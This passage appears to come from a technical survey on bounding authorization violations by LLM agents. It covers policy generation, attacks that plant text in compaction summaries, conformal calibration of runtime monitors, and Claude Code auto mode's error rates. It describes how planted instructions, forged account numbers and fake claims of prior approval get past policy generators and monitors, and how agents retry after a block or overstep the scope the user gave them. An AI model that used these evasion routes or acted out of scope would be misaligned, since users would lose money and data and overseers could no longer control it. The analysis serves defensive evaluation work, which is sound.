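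A policy with valid syntax can still be wrong. *Reparo* (2026) produced valid policies in 99% to 100% of cases by returning a validator's errors to the model for repair, and it separately measures whether the policies' decisions match the expected ones. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model without such help wrote fully correct policies for fewer than one in six of 372 sets of requirements. It most often failed by producing no usable policy, which is inconvenient but safe. More worryingly, it wrote complete rules for denying access in only three of the eight policies that needed them, while a method that split the work into structured steps did so in seven.

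Results also vary between attempts. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) had a model infer access rules from a log of past decisions. Across five random seeds, the model recovered between 56% and 100% of a financial company's nine true rules. Another model, GPT-5.5, wrote valid Cedar for 155 of Vatsa and colleagues' 221 benchmark tasks on the first attempt and for 199 within three attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect about 215 tasks to succeed within three attempts. So failures tend to recur on the same tasks, as violations do.

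### Testing a policy generator

A tester can treat the policy generator like the agent and measure how often it grants too much:

1. Collect requests like those users will make, and write a correct policy for each.
2. Generate a policy from each request, with some requests reworded, and repeat part of the test to see how much the output varies.
3. Use a solver to compare each generated policy with the correct one. Comparing the text isn't enough, because differently written policies can permit the same requests.
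4. Count policies that allow too much separately from those that allow too little.

If none of 300 policies from 300 different requests allows too much, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of over-broad policies. The tester would learn less from ten policies for each of 30 requests, because policies from the same request tend to share errors.

A tester who has no correct policy to compare with can still generate several policies for the same request and check whether they agree. Suppose the invoice assistant's generator writes ten policies for "pay Bob's bill", and eight allow a payment only to the account on record while two allow a payment to anyone. A solver can find this difference automatically, and the difference shows that what the policy permits depends on chance. Agreement wouldn't prove that the policies are right, since all ten could share a mistake.

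An over-broad policy does harm only if the agent uses the excess permission:

P(violation) = P(policy too broad) × P(agent uses the excess, given that it is too broad)

If 2% of policies are too broad and the agent uses the extra permissions in 1% of those cases, a violation occurs in one run in 5,000. But the 1% rate could be much higher if the same text misleads both the policy generator and the agent.

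### When a summary replaces the user's request

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found a common way for this to happen. When a conversation gets too long for a model, the harness performs context compaction, replacing the earlier messages with a model-written summary. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, insert this summary as if it were a message from the user. They did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded.

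The November 2026 study focuses on Progent, a system that reads the user's latest message and has a model write a list of permitted tools, with limits on their use. Progent normally does this once per session. The study had it write a new policy for each request, because agents completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions when restricted to the first policy and in 41 of 60 when given a new one.

In the main experiment, an agent did banking tasks and read a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. The researchers then gave the policy generator different texts in place of the user's latest message and checked whether the new policy granted more than the old one and whether it named the attacker's account.

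| Text that the generator read | Policy granted more | Policy named the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A request to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| A request to continue, with the summary labeled as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The last row shows that the summary did damage only when it appeared to come from the user. In one case, Progent had blocked a transfer to the attacker, the summary listed that transfer as unfinished work, and the next policy allowed it.

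Newer models usually recognised planted instructions. When their summaries kept the attacker's account number, they marked it as suspicious in 219 of 220 cases. But they often missed false data that came without an instruction. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from the attacker and stated a different account number, but contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) with one policy generator and 59% with another, while policies written from the user's own words never allowed it.

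Fei and colleagues prove that better detection can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate document and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. If the system sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) between legitimate and forged texts is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if a reader can always tell them apart. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 90% of legitimate account numbers, it must accept at least 80% of forged ones. Planted instructions are easier to catch because ordinary documents rarely contain commands to an AI agent.

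In the proposed fix, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy generator receives only the user's own messages. Trusted software marks each message with a cryptographic tag on arrival and copies it unchanged at compaction. Before releasing the messages to the generator, a gate checks that they are authentic, complete and in the right order. The completeness check prevents an attacker from dropping a later message, such as a cancellation. If any check fails, the agent gets an empty policy and can do nothing.

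The researchers reran 40 attacked sessions. With the summary in the user's place and no gate, 18 policies named the attacker, 7 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 9 of the user's tasks. With the gate, no policy named the attacker, and no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. The agent completed 13 tasks, or 19 when the harness labeled the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 when no compaction took place. Even with no successful attack in 40 sessions, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%, so the proof that the generator receives only the user's words is stronger evidence than the test.

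The gate can't fill in details the user left out. Five or six of the 40 policies still allowed a payment to the attacker because the user's request hadn't specified a recipient. The tests also replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet built the gate into a commercial agent. In October 2026, OpenAI made a related change to Codex, whose automatic action reviewer now attributes summaries to the assistant, not to the user. A simple filter that the researchers built to imitate this approach worked as well as the gate within a single program, but it accepted forged records from files that the agent could edit.

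### Can intent be translated into rules?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can calculate the right permissions for an agent when it assigns a task, because the task arrives as text that a program can read. According to the paper, companies gave employees permissions by role only because nobody could set them again for every task.

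Vatsa and colleagues' results support this for restricted languages. On requirements for a university, a conference system and a health-records system, AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. A model that wrote policies directly could express 253 of the requests, and its policies decided only 109 correctly.

Mondl and colleagues translated a medical policy of 88 rules into Cedar. Earlier researchers had handwritten checks for only 23 of those rules. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks that had passed the handwritten checks, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. These blocks may be correct, since the policy requires confirmation before every change and the agents had not been working under the Cedar rules. But the study measured only how much of the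 policy the Cedar rules covered. It didn't test whether an agent could still work under them, so it can't rule out that they are too strict.

Other researchers doubt that anyone can fix an agent's authority in advance. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another, and the task can change while the agent is working. Qu and colleagues observe that users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it from context.

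*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* favours translating the user's words into formal rules but explains why the translation is hard to verify. Ideally, the words and the rules would lead to the same decision in every situation the agent could reach. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so any automatic check of this agreement is uncertain. The meaning of some words also depends on the situation, such as "sensitive" in the rule "do not share sensitive data".

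The disagreement is largest for rules that use such words. A program can translate and check the payment cap, but no formal rule about amounts would detect a forged bill. The 46 requests that AutoCedar's vocabulary couldn't express suggest that formal rules can miss part of what even written requirements intend, although unclear source documents caused some of these failures. Users' instructions to agents are usually less explicit than such documents. *SudoBench* takes a middle position, in which programs enforce whatever denials they can check and a better-trained model makes the remaining judgments.

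### Asking the user

Only the user can settle some ambiguities in the requirements. When the requirements leave unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks its reviewer. Agents can also ask during a task. In AuthorizationBench, agents that asked before finishing overstepped less often, although this doesn't prove that asking was the reason.

If an agent asked one question in each of 10,000 runs a day and each answer took ten seconds, people would spend about 28 hours a day answering. They may also stop reading the questions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes users made. But if users approved 93% of prompts without reading them, the prompts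 would stop only 7% of excessive actions.

A system would make better use of the user's attention by asking fewer questions, about decisions that matter more. It could generate several policies from the same request and ask only when a solver finds that they differ on something consequential, such as who may receive money. It could also ask whenever the request does not specify the recipient of a payment, which would have closed the gap that remained in the compaction study. The question would have to show the account number and where it came from, because a user who sees only "Pay the rent?" will approve a payment to the attacker.

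## What can a runtime monitor guarantee when its own judgments can be wrong?

No exact test can decide whether a message contains personal data, so the invoice assistant's personal-data rule needs a runtime monitor. The monitor could be a language model that scores how likely each outgoing message is to break the rule. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor blocks the message.

A runtime monitor can make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of violating actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks. Either rate means little without the other, because a monitor that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and one that blocks nothing has a false-block rate of zero.

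### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor block more messages of both kinds, so misses fall and false blocks rise. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a trade-off curve. To check his calculations, Ray simulated a judge whose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Permitted actions score 0 on average and violations score 2.5. The table gives four points on this judge's curve. Its last column assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, so that the chance of at least one in 50 violating actions getting through at a miss rate of 1% is

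1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

| Miss rate | False-block rate | At least one of 50 violating actions gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 99% |
| 5% | 20% | 92% |
| 1% | 43% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 5% |

In practice, a monitor's misses are rarely independent. If the assistant sends the same message 50 times, a monitor that always gives it the same score will block every copy or none. The figures in the table are closer to what happens when an agent rewords its message after each block.

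Permitted actions usually far outnumber violations, so even a modest false-block rate causes many interruptions. If one message in 1,000 breaks the rule, a monitor with a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 20% blocks about 210 harmless messages for every violation it stops.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, limits how good the trade-off between false blocks and missed violations can be. The best rule blocks an action when the ratio of two probabilities exceeds a threshold: the probability of seeing the available information if the action is a violation, and the probability of seeing it if the action is permitted. No other rule using the same information gives fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. A monitor that already follows this rule needs more information to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

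Ray showed the value of telling a monitor where an instruction came from, using 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. A monitor that sees only the action cannot tell them apart. When the judge also received the instruction's source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored both versions the same in every pair, so the information is useful only to a judge that can interpret it.

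### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from examples, so that the expected miss rate stays at or below a target δ. It needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and it works even with a poor judge. For the personal-data rule, the steps are:

1. Collect n messages that break the rule, labeled correctly and similar to the violations the monitor will meet.
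2. Have the judge score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every message that scores at least that much. If k is zero, block everything.

With 99 labeled violations and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

The method works because a new violation, if it comes from the same source as the 99 examples, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it lands in one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of at most 5%.

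This argument assumes that the examples and the new violations are exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing any probabilities. This is true if they are all independent draws from one source, but not if the company collects its examples from customer emails and then gives the assistant medical records to send, or if a new model makes different kinds of mistakes.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of examples the company might have collected. With 99 examples and a 5% target, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above 9%, and the company would not know whether its own set was one of them.

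A new violation may score lower than all the labeled examples. With n examples, the probability of this is 1/(n + 1), and no threshold taken from the examples can reduce the risk of missing a violation below that. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 labeled violations, a 1% target needs 99, and a 0.1% target needs 999. With fewer, the method returns "block everything" because no other rule is guaranteed to meet the target.

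A target for a whole run is more demanding. If a run has up to 50 actions and the chance of missing any violation must stay below 5%, Ray's method divides the target by 50, so each action has a target of 0.1%, which requires 999 examples. This division is valid even if the misses are correlated. The company could instead calibrate on whole runs, using the lowest score of any violation in each run. A 5% target then requires only 19 such runs, but entire runs must be exchangeable with those in deployment.

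### Why 23 judges blocked everything

Ray tried conformal calibration on 23 language models and safety classifiers. They scored 97 ordinary tasks and 35 malicious goals from AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces. He repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other.

At a target of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything because the sample was too small. A 5% target needs 19 violations, and half of the 35 violations is only 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything.

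At a target miss rate of 10%, the threshold was the lowest violation score in each half. Gemma-2-9B then missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of the permitted items. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the test was so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26.4%, so Ray doesn't count that result as confirmation. Across all 23 judges and four targets, only 26 of the 92 combinations had an upper limit on the miss rate that met the target without blocking everything.

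The judges were also far from perfect. Given a random violation and a random permitted item, the chance that the judge scored the violation higher ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models did not consistently do better. The test gave the judges only the text of each task or goal, without the tool calls or earlier messages that a working monitor could use, so these percentages may not apply in real deployments.

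### A safe average can hide a dangerous field

A calibrated monitor can meet its target on average and still fail where failure does the most harm. For example, an attacker who changes the account number in a payment request takes the money, while changing the reference does little harm.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the error rate for one type of field can exceed a monitor's overall limit. Suppose a monitor guarantees that at most a share α of all fields are both corrupted and allowed through. If one type of field makes up a share p of the total, the rate for that type can be as high as α/p. In the paper's tests, fields that specify a recipient or account made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall guarantee of 1% would allow about 8% of them to be corrupted and allowed through. In one experiment, a monitor with a 10% overall limit let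 through corrupted fields at a rate of 2.9%, but it allowed every recipient field that had been attacked.

To address this, the researchers calibrate a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% target, corrupted recipients got through in at most 0.3% of recipient fields for each of the six models they tested. These results relied on a diagnostic score computed with access to the attacker's text, which a real monitor wouldn't have. Rare fields again have too few examples. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so the researchers couldn't certify them separately at 1% and pooled them with other high-risk fields.

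The percentage in such a guarantee can be a share of different totals. Rahman and colleagues count corrupted fields as a share of all fields of that type, including those nobody attacked. If attackers targeted only 1% of recipient fields, a monitor that blocked nothing would meet a 1% limit. Ray's miss rate is the share of violations that the monitor misses, so a monitor can't meet the target just because attacks are rare.

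*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses another approach, conformal decision theory, which adjusts the monitor as losses come in and limits the average loss over a long period without assuming exchangeability. However, these adjustments depend on someone discovering the losses, and a leaked file may go unnoticed for months. Limiting the long-run average also doesn't rule out a disastrous first leak.

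### Combining several uncertain judgments

A rule often depends on more than one uncertain judgment. In an example from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries to send text based on two earlier messages to an outside service. The policy forbids this if either message contains a particular company's confidential information. A classifier estimates the probability that a message contains such information at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the other.

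A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately would find neither of them sensitive and allow the request. But what matters is the chance that at least one is sensitive. If the two facts are independent, this is

1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.59

The messages may not be independent. The chance that at least one is sensitive is only 0.45 if the cases where each is sensitive overlap as much as possible, but 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if they are never both sensitive. Without information about how the two are related, a monitor can guarantee only that the chance is at most 0.70, so with a limit of 0.5 it should block the request.

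The method, published in June 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, does this calculation for a whole run:

1. It records how each fact depends on earlier ones. For example, a combined file is sensitive if either of its sources is.
2. It gives each starting fact a range of probabilities, taken from a classifier or from a test of how often a tool fails.
3. It looks for the combination of correlations, consistent with those ranges, that makes a violation most likely.
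4. It blocks the action if this worst-case probability is above the limit.

An exact search has to check every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. The researchers therefore use an approximation that tracks facts only singly and in pairs. They prove that its estimate of the risk is never below the true worst case, though it can be too high and cause unnecessary blocks.

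Correlation also matters when two things must both go wrong. If a redaction tool misses personal data 10% of the time, running it twice on the same file reduces the risk to 1% only if the two runs fail independently. A tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, so the risk may still be 10%. In another of the paper's examples, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second and sends the result to a vendor. The chance of a leak is 27.2% assuming independence and 30% in the worst case.

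The researchers tested the method on recorded agent runs, including 197 sequences of shell commands. For those sequences, the table shows what share of the requests with worst-case risk above the limit each method blocked.

| Limit on the risk | New method | Assuming independence | A threshold for each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63.6% | 93.9% |

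By the same standard, the new method blocked nothing unnecessarily in this test. On 377 runs from another benchmark, it also blocked everything it should have, and at least 98.3% of its blocks were correct. A check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

These scores measure how closely the approximation matches an exact calculation. They don't show that the method stops real leaks, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random and themselves added the final sending step to the shell commands. The researchers also left out runs too complex for the exact calculation.

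On long runs, worst-case risk estimates become too pessimistic to be useful. If an agent's message draws on 50 documents, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the documents are independent. The monitor would have to block the message or ask the user. It could use a lower estimate if someone supplied reliable information about the correlations between documents.

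### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The simplest way to evaluate a monitor, counting the violations it would have blocked in an unmonitored agent's logs, can give the wrong answer because the logs don't include what the agent would do after being blocked. It may give up, ask the user, find a permitted route or try the same thing in other words. If the monitor misses 10% of violations and judges each attempt independently, an agent that tries up to five times will get a violation through 41% of the time.

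Ray proved that logs from unmonitored runs, however many there are, can't show how much blocking an agent needs. He describes two agents that behave identically without a monitor and whose actions receive the same scores. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other may propose a new violation, so the second needs more blocking. Their logs from unmonitored runs are the same, so a tester can detect this difference only by running the agents with the monitor switched on.

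Ray did this using a small agent on AgentDojo, with 949 episodes per setting. Both monitors were small language models from the same family as the agent.

| | No monitor | Stricter monitor | Lighter monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The stricter monitor prevented most attacks by blocking more than three-quarters of everything the agent tried. In the office environment, where no attack succeeded even without a monitor, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter monitor interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

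Ray then reran 389 of the episodes and compared each one with and without the stricter monitor. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the monitor, and in five it succeeded only with it. For the lighter monitor the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor to blocking, which sent the agent down a different path. That is plausible, but some of them may be ordinary variation between runs, since 45 attacks succeeded against the unmonitored agent the first time those 389 episodes were run and 38 the second.

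Feedback can also help the user. In the customer-service tests of FORGE, the enforcement system that checks an action's history, agents used the reason for a block to correct their mistakes. A monitor's effect therefore depends partly on the feedback the agent gets after a block, which is another thing we can't learn from old logs.

### When an attacker can influence what the monitor reads

Conformal calibration assumes that new violations resemble the labeled ones, but an attacker has an incentive to make them different. If the monitor reads emails, documents or other text that outsiders can write, an attacker can add material that makes a forbidden action look routine. The action's score then falls below the threshold, even though the action is just as harmful.

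Ray added a short claim of prior approval to the text that the judges read about each of the 35 AgentDojo violations. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose significantly for eight of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models missed fewer violations with the claim, though the difference could be due to chance. Ray used the same claim for every judge, and an attacker who tailored it to one of them might do better.

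In principle, a company can allow for this in advance. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause, and H the number of actions in a run. If the monitor's calibration keeps the chance of a missed violation in a run at or below δ, then under attack

P(run contains a missed violation) ≤ δ + H × η

For a single action with a target of 5% and an η of 3%, the company could meet the target by calibrating to 2%. But this requires a reliable upper limit on η, and testing attacks gives only a lower limit, since a better attack may exist. If η is close to the 20 to 60 points that Ray measured, it exceeds any reasonable target by itself.

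In the worst case, the attacker can make violations look exactly like permitted actions. The monitor then has to treat both the same way, so it can stop every violation only by blocking everything. Fei and colleagues proved a similar limit for systems that try to tell legitimate account numbers from forged ones. The payment cap and the revocation rule don't have this weakness, because the monitor can check them without judging any text.

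### Error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

One defence is to keep the attacker's text away from the monitor. Anthropic did this in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the coding agent work without asking the user to approve each step. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews each potentially risky action before it takes effect. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, where planted instructions would appear. It doesn't see the agent's explanations either, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A separate filter scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

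The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage with written reasoning reviews whatever the quick check flags. Anthropic's original figures show the trade-off between misses and false blocks in a real product:

| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
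| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the quick check flagged. It removed most false blocks, but it also let more violations through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could be between about 8% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

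Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports newer figures from a study of 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. As the testers' attention faded, their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, they weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might read more carefully.

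Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points. The August article doesn't give a new false-block rate.

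After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, decisions return to the user. If every attempt at a violation had an independent 11% chance of passing, an agent that kept trying would still succeed within three attempts about 30% of the time. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Limits that nobody stated

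Independent tests of auto mode have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in April on deliberately ambiguous requests, and auto mode approved most out-of-scope actions. Many actions that changed something never reached the classifier.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026) used the same tasks to test the permission checkers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The researchers recorded what the agents tried to do and what the checkers decided, then later resubmitted the same actions with a sentence stating the limit added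 to the request.

| Checker | Misses, original request | False blocks, original request | Misses, limit stated | False blocks, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so no checker had a way to identify those limits. These miss rates therefore reflect the missing information more than the checkers' judgment. Auto mode's miss rates of 11% and 54% are compatible because the first was measured on obviously dangerous commands and the second on actions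 that mostly broke limits the user never mentioned.

The checkers' decisions also varied between attempts. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times with the original requests, and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A monitor built on a language model therefore needs repeated tests, just as the agent does.

Replacing the checker with a stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, so the miss rate alone would make the stronger model look much better than it was.

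A checker may be unable to apply a limit even when it is stated. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common procedure and stated limits. The models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't see the tool results and 4% when they could. Codex's checker had a different problem in one run, where it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky.

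As the job cancellations show, hiding tool results from auto mode's classifier protects it from planted text but also hides facts it needs. A monitor could avoid much of this conflict by getting those facts from a source that attackers can't write to, such as the scheduler's record of who owns each job. Anthropic has already done something similar for commands that might discard unsaved code, by showing the classifier the current state of the code repository before it decides.

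## How do the separate tests combine, and when do their results expire?

The invoice assistant can commit a violation only if it requests something out of scope, the policy permits the request, and the runtime monitor lets it through. A company can multiply the rates of these three events to get the violation rate, provided it measured each one on the right cases.

### Multiplying the rates

Suppose, for illustration, that 19% of runs contain an out-of-scope request, and never more than one. The policy permits 10% of those requests, and the monitor misses 5% of the ones the policy permits. Then

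P(violation) = 0.19 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00095

or 0.095% of runs.

| Stage | Runs remaining out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| The assistant makes an out-of-scope request | 19,000 |
| The policy permits it | 1,900 |
| The monitor misses it | 95 |

This calculation works even if the safeguards aren't independent, as long as each rate is measured on cases that passed the previous safeguard. The monitor's 5% miss rate must therefore come from requests like the 1,900 that the policy permits. If the testers used easier cases, such as obvious attacks, the miss rate on those 1,900 could be as high as 100%. The evidence would then support only the 1.9% violation rate measured before the monitor, which at 10,000 runs a day means up to 190 violations a day instead of nine or ten.

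Testing the monitor on all 19,000 out-of-scope requests would support a figure in between. A 5% miss rate means 950 misses. All of them could be among the 1,900 requests that the policy permits, so the violation rate could be as high as 0.95%. Misses may well concentrate among those requests, because a request that the policy permits often looks like ordinary work.

The test needs out-of-scope requests that the policy permits, and at these rates it takes about 5,300 runs to produce 100 of them. This is why testers are tempted to invent easier cases. Even 100 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. To have 95% confidence in the product of three upper limits, a tester can split the 5% chance of error equally among them, which means about 98.3% confidence in each. Five misses in 100 cases then give an upper limit of about 12% on the miss rate, more than double the 5% rate used in the calculation.

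The product also leaves out retries after a block, which only a test of whole runs with every safeguard switched on would include.

A low violation rate per run can also be misleading if the monitor blocks a lot of legitimate work. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, defines a different rate, the share of a filter's accepted outputs that are invalid. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and equally confident when right and wrong, a filter based on confidence leaves that share at 10%. Similarly, a monitor that blocked half of all requests at random would halve the number of violations without changing their share of the actions that took effect.

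### Is a three-layer structure required?

In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, proposed a design that makes such conditional rates explicit. Each layer guarantees some property with a stated probability, assuming that the layer before it has kept its own guarantee. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents and bring water if they need it:

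- The user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instruction and the home's rules, before the robot observes anything.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements as they happen, for example by limiting the force of its arm.

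The robot is safe only if all three layers succeed. With illustrative success rates, each conditional on the layers before, the probability is

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

The robot's success rates multiply because each layer guards against a different danger, and one failure is enough to cause harm. For the invoice assistant, the failure rates multiply because a violation has to get past every safeguard. Both calculations assume that the layers fail independently. If a shared weakness makes them tend to fail together, then for the same individual failure rates, the robot is safer than calculated and the invoice assistant is more dangerous.

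The paper calculates the probability that the robot is safe by two supposedly exact methods and gets 0.826 and 0.857, so its illustrative inputs must contradict each other. It also gives a "lower bound" of 0.830, which is above the first value. The formula for this bound actually gives an upper bound, because it leaves out the chance that all three layers fail together. Subtracting the layers' overall failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% from 100% gives a valid lower bound of 77%.

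Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs at least these three stages, because the facts each stage checks become available at different times. Their proof assumes that the system must settle the user's permission before it observes the world, that safe operation depends on sensor data, and that safe movement depends on a path that exists only while the robot is moving. These assumptions suit a robot much better than an office assistant. The invoice assistant controls no movement, and nobody can tell whether a payment is in scope until someone has read the bill.

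The claim is also hard to refute. If a single component makes all the checks one after another, the paper counts it as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so a successful one-component system would not be a counterexample.

A weaker conclusion holds for software agents. A check can use only the facts that exist when it runs, and clear boundaries between checks let testers measure the conditional rates separately. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these rates for language-model agents is unsolved, and they don't regard their bounds as certificates that a company could rely on yet.

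### Assurance cases

Some evidence, such as a proof about the policy, isn't a rate, so it can't be multiplied with the rates from other tests. Both kinds of evidence can be combined in an assurance case, a structured document that states a claim, the arguments and evidence for it, and the assumptions that would defeat it if false.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. It claims that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four narrower claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. The report also lists limitations, including that the models' capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

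New evidence can weaken such a case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from an earlier rating of "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

For the invoice assistant, the main claim might be that it commits an executed violation in at most 0.1% of runs on its current work. Four narrower claims could support it:

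| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments never exceed the daily cap | A solver's proof about the rule, and tests of the enforcement point | A route to the bank that avoids the check, or a running total that isn't updated |
| Nothing leaves after the user revokes access | The same kinds of evidence | A rule that covers emails but not payments |
| Personal data rarely reaches an unapproved recipient | The assistant's rate of attempts, and the monitor's miss rate on those attempts | New kinds of document, or text written to mislead the monitor |
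| The assistant rarely pays a bill that the user would have rejected | Runs on realistic inboxes, and red teaming | Unrealistic scenarios, better attackers, or a model that behaves well only in tests |

If the assumptions in the first two rows hold, those rows contribute no violations, and the whole 0.1% is available for the other two. The rates for those two are added because either kind of failure alone can cause a violation. The last row is the weakest, since a forged bill can satisfy every written rule.

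### What ends the validity of a result

A behavioural result applies only to the model, harness, kind of work and attackers it was tested with. Proofs about the policy and tests of the enforcement point stay valid longer because they don't depend on what the model tends to do.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Policy analysis and enforcement tests | Violation rates, attack success rates, and the monitor's miss rate on the new model's requests |
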